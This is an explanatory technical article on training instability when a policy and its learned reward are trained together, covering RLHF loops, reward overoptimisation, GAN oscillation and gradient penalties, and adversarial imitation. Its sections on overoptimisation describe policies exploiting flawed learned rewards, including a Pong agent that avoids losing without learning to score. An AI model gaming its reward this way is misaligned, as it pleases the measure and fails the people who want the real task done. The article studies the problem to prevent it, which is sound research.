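# Instability when a policy and its learned reward are trained together

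## Why a policy and its reward are trained together

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Training then makes high-scoring actions more likely. For many tasks, such as writing a good summary or a helpful answer, nobody knows how to write the scoring rule as a program. Most people can still read two summaries and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect such choices, fit a second model that predicts them, and use its scores as the reward.

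OpenAI cited reinforcement learning from human feedback when it announced ChatGPT, and the technique has since become a standard part of training chatbots. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists it as one of three kinds of training that follow a language model's initial training on text. The other two are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

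RLHF trains two models. The policy is the model that acts or answers, such as a game-playing agent, a simulated robot or a chatbot. The reward model is a learned function that scores the policy's behaviour in place of a human judge. The true reward is what people actually want, and nobody can compute it directly. In simulations, researchers replace the human with a known function or a larger "gold" reward model so that they can measure the true reward.

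Developers fit the reward model on samples from the policy and train the policy on the reward model's scores, so each model's training depends on the other. Adversarial imitation has the same circular structure, except that its reward model learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from an expert's demonstrations.

### The loop and its two objectives

In each pass of the training loop, the policy generates two or more answers to each of many prompts, and people mark which answer they prefer. Developers fit the reward model to those choices, then train the policy to score well on it. They can then sample from the new policy and start again. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that practitioners either repeat the steps in sequence or run them at the same time.

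The reward model's parameters, φ, minimise this loss:

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D_\pi}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here x is a prompt, y_w is the answer the person preferred and y_l is the one they rejected. D_π is the distribution of labelled pairs whose answers come from some policy π. 𝔼 means an average, r_φ(x, y) is the reward for answer y, and σ is the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer over another is σ of their difference in reward. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. The higher-reward answer has a 73% chance of being preferred if it leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. The loss depends only on these differences, so adding ten points to every answer's reward leaves it unchanged.

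The policy's parameters, θ, maximise a different quantity:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, weighted by β. KL divergence is the average of log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's answers, and it measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this training. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy's answers varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of answer on which the reward model was fitted.

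For a fixed reward model, this problem has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and the reward model scores one of them one point higher. The best policy picks the higher-scored answer 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% of the time at β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1. If the one-point gap is a mistake, the best policy at a low β still picks the higher-scored answer almost every time.

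The reward model's loss depends on the policy through D_π, and the policy's objective depends on the reward model through r_φ. Each update treats the other learner as fixed, so it doesn't account for how the other will respond. A generative adversarial network (GAN) similarly trains one network to produce samples and another to tell them from real data, and the two can circle a solution without reaching it.

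### Three schedules

Designers can choose how often the two learners take turns. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines three options, using batches of 64 prompts with one simulated human choice per prompt.

The simplest method is to fit the reward model once. Developers fit it to labelled answers that all come from the starting policy, then use that same model for the rest of the policy's training.

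Another option is to refit in rounds, each of which consists of collecting labels, refitting the reward model and training the policy. Asghari and colleagues used rounds of 400 batches. At the start of each round, they sampled from the latest policy, then retrained both models from their initial parameters on all the labels gathered so far. Chatbot developers have used rounds for years. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) introduced "iterated online RLHF" because its reward models lacked data on high-scoring answers, and Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) went through five versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

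In interleaved training, the most extreme form of joint training, the reward model takes a small step after every batch and then the policy does, with no restart. The online algorithm in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collects a single new comparison per iteration before updating both. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives a practical example, updating a reward model for written critiques at every training iteration, before it scores anything, because the critiques change as the model writing them learns.

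These distinctions are less clear in real systems, but fitting the reward once and stopping is now the exception. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, reports that production pipelines rarely consist of a single pass, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a shift in research from isolated reward models towards joint updating.

### Why a reward fitted once goes wrong

The case for going round the loop more than once starts from a failure called overoptimisation: the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in simulation. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the human and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels and then optimised policies against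 them. The gold score rose at first and later declined. For reinforcement learning the curve followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where π_init is the starting policy, whose gold score counts as zero, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Some algebra on this formula puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). At 2.7 times that distance the policy is no better than when it started.

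A KL penalty did not fix this. In their runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. It suggests that the penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model but does not improve the reward model.

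More labels help up to a point, but *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited labels on the starting policy's answers can leave the reward wrong for later policies. The argument applies when the reward model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot represent the true reward everywhere. Its best fit then depends on the distribution of its training data, so the best fit for the starting policy's answers is generally not the best fit for a later policy's answers. The mismatch typically begins after the first policy update.

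In an invented example, x is the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and the true reward is 4x − x², which is highest at 200 words. The reward model can only represent straight lines, r = wx. The starting policy writes answers of 50 and 150 words, whose true rewards are 1.75 and 3.75. People prefer the longer one 88% of the time, and the best fit is w = 2, which predicts that rate exactly. More comparisons of the same kind would still give w = 2. The policy then trains on this reward until its answers reach 400 words. The reward model scores these answers 8, but their true reward is 0, worse than that of the 50-word answer. Only comparisons that include longer answers could reveal the mistake, and the starting policy does not write such answers.

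*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that, with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. This law closely fitted the paper's experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 labels. By this formula, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the log M ceiling by only about 12%. But the proof assumes that the compared pairs were chosen without any information about the rewards. That holds for samples from an untrained starting policy, but not for samples from a policy that has learned something about which answers score well. The log M ceiling therefore does not apply when a policy and its reward are trained together on the policy's own samples.

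Gao and colleagues also estimated how much the loop might raise the gold score. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by b·d·log k. At the distance where the gold score would peak with a single reward model, four rounds would more than double it. They did not test this estimate, and its assumptions are generous. Keeping a and b constant means that each new reward model is as reliable around the current policy as the original was around the starting one, whatever the earlier rounds did to the policy's samples. Much of the dispute about joint training is over whether this holds.

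### The early experiments

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the loop to modern neural networks, training policies to control simulated robots and play seven Atari games. The policy trained on the current reward model while people compared one- to two-second clips of the policy's recent behaviour and the reward model trained on all comparisons so far. On the robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

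The researchers then removed pieces of the system to see which mattered. One variant, which used only comparisons from the beginning of training, performed poorly. On Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Their explanation is that the situations the agent encounters change as it learns, so a reward model fitted early captures only part of the true reward. Pong fits this explanation well because a beginner mostly loses points, so early clips plausibly teach the reward model a lot about losing and little about winning. The Atari curves average only three runs, and the researchers don't report how often the volleys appeared, so the example doesn't show how common this failure is.

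The same paper also reports that training on learned rewards tended to be less stable and to vary more between runs, though average performance was comparable. The team chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly in the direction of higher reward, because they work better when the reward changes. On Atari, the team also trained the reward model for 200 epochs before the policy began to learn, to reduce the chance of "irreversibly learning a bad policy based on an untrained predictor". Concern about premature convergence, where training settles on an early reward error that the policy's own samples no longer expose, therefore dates back to the start of the deep-learning version of the method.

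Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended joint training to language, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They fitted the reward model before policy training, then refitted it 19 times over the policy's two million training episodes. Each refit started from the original language model with a new output layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. Of the labels collected during training, three-quarters came in the first half. For comparison, they trained other policies on a reward fitted once, with the same number of labels.

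Refitting the reward helped with summarisation but made no visible difference when the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. With 5,000 labels each, evaluators split 50–50 on the cheerful continuations and 52–48 in favour of refitting on the descriptive ones. For summarisation, with 60,000 labels each, evaluators preferred the refitted version on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The style tasks needed very little data, which may be why a reward fitted once was good enough.

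The summarisation result deserves some caution because training runs varied a lot and the team could do only a few. They concede that the gap on ROUGE, an automatic quality measure, may be largely noise. In the human comparisons, the Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels lost to the one trained on 30,000 on 60% of posts. The winning summarisers had also learned to copy, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Evaluators still preferred them to human-written summaries, perhaps because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. Changing when the reward is updated would not fix a reward fitted to such judgements.

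Ziegler and colleagues reported that interleaving was difficult. The software was complicated, and a bug in data collection, reward fitting or policy training would break the whole run. It was hard to debug one learner while the other kept changing. By the time they identified a careless labeller, the bad labels might already have gone into the reward model. They recommended collecting labels in large batches instead, and freezing the reward while the policy trains. Stiennon and colleagues followed that advice, retraining on the accumulated data after each batch of labels, and their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. They also used larger models and supervised labellers more closely, so the schedule may not be the reason for their success.

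### How a run can end

A fixed point is a policy and reward model pair that neither update would change. It is stable if training returns nearby pairs to it. At a good fixed point, the policy earns a high true reward, and the reward model correctly ranks the policy's answers against the alternatives the policy might move to.

At a bad fixed point, the policy and reward model have also stopped changing, and the training curves can look the same as in a successful run, but the true reward is low. Casper and colleagues describe how a run can reach such a point. If the reward model overrates some feature, answers with that feature fill up the feedback data, while answers with an underrated feature disappear from it. Once the policy has stopped producing the underrated answers, new labels are unlikely to correct the error.

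In a lasting oscillation, the reward model corrects an error, the policy shifts to exploit the corrected version, and the new samples pull the reward model back towards its earlier error, so the run never settles.

The learned reward doesn't reliably show which of these outcomes is happening. It rises during overoptimisation, and its scale can change at every refit. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, rescaled theirs each time to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's answers. Distinguishing the outcomes requires fresh human comparisons or, in simulation, a gold reward.

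The remaining outcome is collapse after early progress. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier interleaved algorithms "tank" after some number of batches. Returning to a policy saved before the drop, or lowering the learning rate to delay it, reduced performance. They avoided the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal the policy receives. A frozen reward can also make performance rise and then fall, but an out-of-date reward cannot fully explain the collapse in these runs, because the reward model got fresh labels from the current policy after every batch.

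## How two learners can circle a solution without reaching it

Generative adversarial networks are useful for studying oscillation because a version with only two parameters oscillates, and a reader can check every step by hand. The same analysis leads to a remedy that image and video models still use.

### The game

A GAN's generator turns random noise z into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator gives any sample x a score D(x), and its training pushes the scores of real and generated samples apart. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, write both objectives as one formula:

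$$L(\theta,\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[f(D_\psi(G_\theta(z)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f(-D_\psi(x))\big]$$

Here θ denotes the generator's parameters and ψ the discriminator's. The first average is over noise and the second is over real data. The original GAN uses f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)), which equals log σ(t), the function in the reward model's loss.

Each discriminator update raises L, and each generator update lowers it. Under this sign convention, a high score means a sample is probably generated, so training moves the generator's samples towards low scores. The negative of the score therefore works as a reward for the generator, which is why GANs are relevant to learned rewards.

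If both networks are flexible enough, the game has a solution in which the generator reproduces the real data exactly and the discriminator scores all of it 0. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither network can improve its own objective by changing alone. But training isn't guaranteed to find it.

### A GAN with two parameters

Mescheder and colleagues reduce the game to an example they call the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. The real data are always 0, and the generator always outputs a number θ. The discriminator is a straight line through the origin, D(x) = ψx, so its only parameter is the slope ψ. The equilibrium is θ = 0 and ψ = 0.

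In this case L = f(θψ) + f(0). Its derivative is f′(θψ)ψ with respect to θ and f′(θψ)θ with respect to ψ. The generator moves down its derivative and the discriminator moves up, so with infinitely small steps the pair follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -f'(\theta\psi)\,\psi, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = f'(\theta\psi)\,\theta$$

For the logistic loss, f′ is always positive. The slope therefore rises whenever the generated sample is to the right of the real data, and the sample moves left whenever the slope is positive.

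Suppose training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0. The slope rises, and the sample starts to move left. The slope is steepest when the sample reaches 0, so the sample moves past 0. The slope then starts to fall, but the sample keeps moving left until the slope reaches zero. Then the same thing happens in the other direction.

When θ = 0, the generator's output is exactly right, but the slope still pushes it away. The slope's update is proportional to θ, so the slope isn't corrected at that moment.

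The distance from the equilibrium never changes. Half the squared distance, (θ² + ψ²)/2, changes at the rate

$$\theta\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} + \psi\,\frac{d\psi}{dt} = -f'(\theta\psi)\,\theta\psi + f'(\theta\psi)\,\theta\psi = 0$$

The pair moves around a circle forever, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and back. The generator's output is perfect twice per lap, so someone who checked at one of those moments could think training had succeeded.

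### What an imaginary eigenvalue means

Most games have no conserved distance, but there is a more general test. Close to an equilibrium, the updates are nearly linear in the parameters, and a matrix called the Jacobian records how much each update changes when each parameter changes slightly. For the Dirac-GAN it is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -f'(0) \\ f'(0) & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros on the diagonal mean that neither parameter pulls itself back towards its equilibrium value. Each responds only to the other, with opposite signs.

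The eigenvalues λ of this matrix describe motion that changes over time as e^(λt). The error shrinks if λ is a negative real number and grows if λ is a positive one. Here λ² = −f′(0)², so λ = ±f′(0)i. Because e^(iωt) = cos ωt + i sin ωt always has length 1, an imaginary eigenvalue means that the learners circle the solution at a constant distance. With the logistic loss, f′(0) = 1/2, so one lap takes 4π, or about 12.6, units of time. If the eigenvalues are −a ± bi, the learners circle at rate b while their distance from the solution shrinks at rate a, so they spiral inward.

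This kind of circling needs at least two objectives, so gradient descent on one fixed loss can't do it. Berard, Gidel and colleagues point out in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) that the Jacobian for a single loss is a symmetric matrix of second derivatives, and symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues.

The test is inconclusive when the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, because the small terms that the linear approximation leaves out could still pull the pair slowly inwards or outwards. In the Dirac-GAN, the distance from the equilibrium is constant, so the pair moves neither inwards nor outwards. Mescheder and colleagues show that the non-saturating GAN, a common variant with a slightly different generator objective, has the same eigenvalues but does converge, extremely slowly, when the steps are infinitely small. For the logistic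 loss, their formula implies that the distance falls roughly as √(8/t). Getting within 0.1 of the equilibrium takes about 64 laps, and within 0.01 about 6,400.

### Finite steps turn the circle into a spiral

Real training takes steps of some finite size h. If both learners update at the same time from the same starting values, the new squared distance near the equilibrium is

$$(\theta - hf'(0)\psi)^2 + (\psi + hf'(0)\theta)^2 = \big(1 + h^2 f'(0)^2\big)(\theta^2 + \psi^2)$$

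Each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + h²f′(0)²), which is always more than 1. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains this geometrically. The continuous path is a circle, and a finite step follows the tangent, so it always ends outside the circle.

With the logistic loss and h = 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by a factor of about 1.00125 per step, so it doubles in about 555 steps, or 4.4 laps. With h = 0.01, doubling takes about 55,000 steps, or 44 laps. A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but doesn't stop it.

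Alternating updates change this. The generator updates first, and the discriminator then updates using the generator's new position. The table compares the two schemes starting from θ = 0.1 and ψ = 0, with a large step size of 1 and f′ held at 1/2.

| Step | Simultaneous (θ, ψ) | Distance | Alternating (θ, ψ) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.100, 0.000) | 0.100 | (0.100, 0.000) | 0.100 |
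| 1 | (0.100, 0.050) | 0.112 | (0.100, 0.050) | 0.112 |
| 2 | (0.075, 0.100) | 0.125 | (0.075, 0.088) | 0.115 |
| 3 | (0.025, 0.138) | 0.140 | (0.031, 0.103) | 0.108 |
| 4 | (−0.044, 0.150) | 0.156 | (−0.020, 0.093) | 0.095 |

After 12 steps, just short of a full lap, the simultaneous pair is 0.38 from the equilibrium, while the alternating pair never gets further from it than about 0.115. Bailey and colleagues prove that alternating updates conserve a slightly different quantity, which in this example is θ² + ψ² − hf′(0)θψ. The pair therefore stays on an ellipse as long as h is below 2/f′(0), which is 4 with the logistic loss. Physicists use the same method to simulate planetary orbits, because it keeps small errors from adding up until the simulated planet leaves its orbit.

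*Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) notes that GAN practitioners widely use alternating updates, although most of the theory covers simultaneous ones. Alternation prevents the outward spiral, and although the pair still doesn't converge, its average position does. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that, in a similar two-parameter game, the distance from the running average of the alternating parameters to the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/t. With simultaneous updates, even the average diverges.

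Giving the discriminator more updates than the generator doesn't help either. In the analysis by Mescheder and colleagues, five discriminator updates per generator update leave the pair circling and lower the largest safe step size from 4 to about 1.8. The Dirac-GAN also didn't converge when they gave the two learners different learning rates.

### Circling in full-sized networks

The Dirac-GAN is so simple that it could easily be a special case. A year earlier, Nagarajan and Kolter had proved in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) that ordinary GAN training converges near an equilibrium under certain conditions.

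The two results are compatible because the proof assumes, roughly, that real and generated samples cover the same region near the equilibrium, but two single points overlap only when θ is exactly 0. When the samples form overlapping clouds, a sloping discriminator scores some real and some generated points wrongly, so its own training flattens it. Mescheder and colleagues check this by adding Gaussian noise to both points. With the logistic loss and noise of standard deviation 1, the eigenvalues become about −0.25 ± 0.43i, and the pair spirals inwards.

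Images are probably closer to the Dirac case. Most combinations of pixels look like static, so real photographs occupy a thin sheet within the space of possible images. Ordinary GAN training does nothing to flatten the discriminator in directions that lead off this sheet.

Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, measured the eigenvalues of a small neural GAN. The real data formed eight tight clusters arranged in a circle, and each network had four hidden layers of 16 units. Over 20,000 steps, with both networks updated simultaneously, the generator kept jumping between clusters and never settled. Most of the eigenvalues near the equilibrium were almost purely imaginary.

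Such eigenvalues are a problem even when they have a small negative real part. For a pair −a ± bi, simultaneous updates converge only if

$$h < \frac{2a}{a^2 + b^2}$$

With b = 1 and a = 0.01, the step size has to be below 0.02. With a = 0.001, it has to be below 0.002, and convergence is also ten times slower per unit of time. A GAN could therefore be stable in theory but need too many steps to train in practice.

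Berard and colleagues looked for rotation in GANs trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. They drew a straight line from the parameters early in training to the final ones and measured the angle between that line and the direction of the joint update. They found substantial rotation around the final point for several GAN objectives. The networks still reached stable points and produced good images, so rotation alone doesn't mean training has failed.

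They also found that the generator often wasn't at a minimum of its own loss. It could have lowered that loss if the discriminator had stayed fixed, but the discriminator's updates kept it in place. Their analogy is a ball that stays on a saddle because the saddle is spinning. A pair like this is stable only while both learners keep updating, so freezing one could let the other move away from that point.

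### A penalty that makes the circling die out

In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator's slope has no reason to return to zero. A gradient penalty supplies one by charging the discriminator for steepness. Mescheder and colleagues study a simple version, R₁, which applies at the real data:

$$R_1(\psi) = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|\nabla_x D_\psi(x)\|^2\big]$$

The constant γ sets its strength. A second version, R₂, applies the same charge at the generated samples. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so both penalties equal γψ²/2 and add −γψ to the discriminator's update. The Jacobian's bottom-right entry changes from 0 to −γ, and the eigenvalues become

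$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2}$$

For any positive γ, both eigenvalues have a negative real part. With the logistic loss and γ = 0.2, they are −0.1 ± 0.49i. The learners still circle the solution, but each lap cuts their distance from it to 28% of its previous value. With simultaneous steps of 0.1, the distance halves about every 79 steps on average, whereas without the penalty it doubled about every 555 steps.

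The rotation disappears at γ = 2f′(0), which is 1 here, where both eigenvalues are −0.5. A stronger penalty slows convergence again, because it keeps the discriminator's slope small and so gives the generator only a small gradient. At γ = 2 the eigenvalues are about −0.13 and −1.87, and the one nearer zero limits the convergence rate.

The penalty can also be too weak for the step size h. Putting these eigenvalues into the limit on h shows that, while the pair is still rotating, simultaneous updates converge only if h is below γ/f′(0)², which is 4γ with the logistic loss. With steps of 0.1, the pair spirals outwards at a penalty of 0.01 and spirals inwards only if γ is above 0.025.

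Mescheder and colleagues extend the result to general GANs. With either penalty and small enough steps, training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium. The proof also assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, which a real network rarely can. In their experiments on all 1,000 ImageNet categories and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels, the generated images soon lost most of their variety without a penalty, while R₁ kept training stable.

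The penalty's target also matters. WGAN-GP, a popular earlier method, pulls the discriminator's slope towards a fixed positive value, so the discriminator still pushes a generator that is already correct, and training doesn't converge on the Dirac-GAN. WGAN-GP has nonetheless worked well in practice, which Mescheder and colleagues don't explain. That is a good reason not to assume that every real system behaves like this toy example.

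Damping can also come from the generator's side. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) pulls the generator towards a moving average of its own past parameters. The paper adds that average to the Dirac-GAN as a third variable and shows that any positive pull gives all three eigenvalues a negative real part.

### Cycling, divergence and mode collapse

GAN failures need different fixes, although people often call them all "instability". In cycling, the parameters stay within bounds and keep returning to similar values. In divergence, the parameters or gradients grow until training breaks down. In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample in the real data, and this can happen while both losses look steady. The Dirac-GAN can show cycling and divergence, but not mode collapse, because its data contain only one kind of sample.

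Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, treat convergence and variety as separate problems. For variety, they use a "relativistic" loss, which replaces the separate scores of real and generated samples with a difference:

$$L(\theta,\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{z,x}\big[f\big(D_\psi(G_\theta(z)) - D_\psi(x)\big)\big]$$

A loss that compares each generated sample with a real one has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss. Under the ordinary GAN loss, the generator can do well by moving all its samples just past a single boundary between real and generated data. The paired comparison prevents this.

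The new loss does not stop the cycling. In the Dirac-GAN the real sample scores 0, so L is f(θψ), which differs from the original only by a constant, and the updates are identical. Huang and colleagues reuse the earlier proofs, which give the same circle, the same eigenvalues ±f′(0)i and the same fix. (Their printed formula for the penalised eigenvalues has f′(0) where their matrix implies f′(0)².) They then prove that the relativistic loss with R₁ or R₂ converges near an equilibrium in general GANs.

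Their test on StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, shows that a GAN can train stably and still miss almost a third of its data. With R₁ alone, training diverged early under both losses, and varying the penalty strength from 0.1 to 100 did not fix this for the relativistic loss. With both penalties, training was stable under both losses, but the generator trained with the ordinary loss produced only 693 kinds of image, while the one trained with the relativistic loss produced all 1,000.

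The failure of R₁ alone also shows a limit of the theory, which guarantees convergence only near an equilibrium. Early in training, the generated samples are far from the real ones, and a penalty at the real data hardly affects the discriminator's slope elsewhere. In the runs that diverged, the discriminator's gradient on generated samples exploded.

The full model, R3GAN, did well on standard image benchmarks scored by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. On faces at 256 × 256 pixels, R3GAN scored 2.75 and the older StyleGAN2 scored 3.78. On ImageNet at 64 × 64, R3GAN scored 2.09 with one pass through the network, while a diffusion model that needed 79 passes scored 2.23.

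The loss accounts for only a small part of this improvement. In shorter runs on the faces, the researchers first removed StyleGAN2's tricks, which gave an FID of 12.46. The new loss lowered that to 11.65, and a modern architecture then lowered it to 7.05. They argue that the stable loss made it possible to change the architecture, which is plausible, but they don't report results for the new architecture with the old loss. They also hadn't tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

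### Larger networks

Later work has tried the same penalties on bigger models, with mixed results. Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, trained a video GAN with about 16 billion parameters. An exact R₁ penalty was impractical at that size, so they penalised the difference between the discriminator's scores for a real sample and a slightly noisy copy of it. They found this penalty critical for preventing collapse. Even with it, the generator's quality began to degrade during the image stage of training, so they kept a version from after 350 updates, before the decline.

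Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, used the relativistic loss with approximate versions of both penalties. Their larger models diverged at the learning rate that had worked for a small one. The same learning rate changes a wider network's output more per step, so they reduced it in proportion to width. This fits the Dirac-GAN result that the right penalty depends on the step size. With that change and a pretrained vision model in the discriminator, their largest model reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 × 256.

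In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the penalties alone didn't prevent divergence. A standard transformer trained with the relativistic loss and both penalties diverged at all three penalty strengths they tried, with FIDs above 170. They attribute this to the many different generators that can produce the same data. Each matches noise to images in its own way, and the loss doesn't favour any of them, so the generator keeps drifting from one to another. Adding a term that favours outputs close to the input noise lowered the best FID in the same test to about 54.

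The Dirac-GAN can't reproduce this failure, because only one value of θ matches its data. A gradient penalty flattens the discriminator around a correct generator, but it doesn't favor one correct generator over another.

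## Learned rewards that are GAN discriminators

In adversarial imitation, the learned reward is a GAN discriminator. Developers use this method when they have recordings of an expert, such as a skilled controller steering a simulated robot, but no written reward. The discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Ho and Ermon introduced the method in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL).

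A simpler option is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to copy the expert's action in each recorded situation. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) explains that a small mistake takes such a policy into a situation slightly unlike the recordings, where another mistake is more likely, so the errors compound. A GAIL policy, by contrast, trains in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

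### The best discriminator depends on the policy

Let p(x) be the probability that the expert produces behaviour x, and q(x) the probability that the policy does. D(x) now means the estimated probability that x came from the expert, so high scores are good for the policy. Given equal amounts of both kinds of behaviour, the discriminator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

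Each x contributes p log D + q log(1 − D). The derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero at

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \log p(x) - \log q(x)$$

The second expression, the log-odds, is often used as the reward. If the policy matches the expert, D* is ½ for every behaviour and the log-odds are 0, so every action gets the same reward.

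Suppose an expert turns left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. The table gives the best discriminator for three policies.

| Policy turns left | D*(left) | D*(right) | Log-odds, left | Log-odds, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.46 | 0.80 | −0.17 | 1.39 |

The expert is the same in every row, but the reward for turning left goes from positive to zero to negative. The reward measures only whether the current policy turns left too rarely or too often compared with the expert. If the developer froze the first row's discriminator and trained the policy to maximise its score, the policy would learn to turn left every time.

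A KL penalty can prevent this. With β = 1 and the 50–50 policy as the reference, the exact solution from the first section multiplies each probability by e raised to the reward. That gives 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 for left and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for right, which are the expert's probabilities. In principle, one perfect discriminator and one perfect policy update would be enough to match the expert. But real discriminators learn from limited samples and are least reliable where the policy rarely goes, so practical methods take many small steps.

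A discriminator can also hinder training by being too accurate. Wiatrak, Albrecht and Nystrom (2019), in *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain that when real and generated samples barely overlap, a near-perfect discriminator gives the generator almost no gradient. A policy needs only a score for each attempt, so whether it has a similar problem depends on how the developer turns the discriminator's output, D, into a reward. If two attempts have D = 0.001 and D = 0.0001, the reward −log(1 − D) gives them nearly equal scores of 0.0010 and 0.0001. Using the log-odds as the reward gives −6.9 and −9.2, which still separates them clearly.

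### When the policy's probabilities are known

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward that explains an expert's behaviour. Its maximum-entropy version assumes that the expert follows a trajectory τ, a whole sequence of situations and actions, with probability

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}$$

Here c_θ is a learned cost, or negative reward, and a trajectory whose cost is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times less likely. Z is the sum of e^(−c_θ) over all possible trajectories, and a real robot has too many to list. Guided cost learning trains a policy to produce varied, low-cost trajectories, then estimates Z from a sample of them, correcting for how often the policy produces each one.

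Finn and colleagues proved that this algorithm is a GAN with one change. A policy, unlike most image generators, can compute the probability q(τ) of what it just did. They put that number into the discriminator, leaving only the cost and Z to learn:

$$D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}}{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c_\theta(\tau)} + q(\tau)}$$

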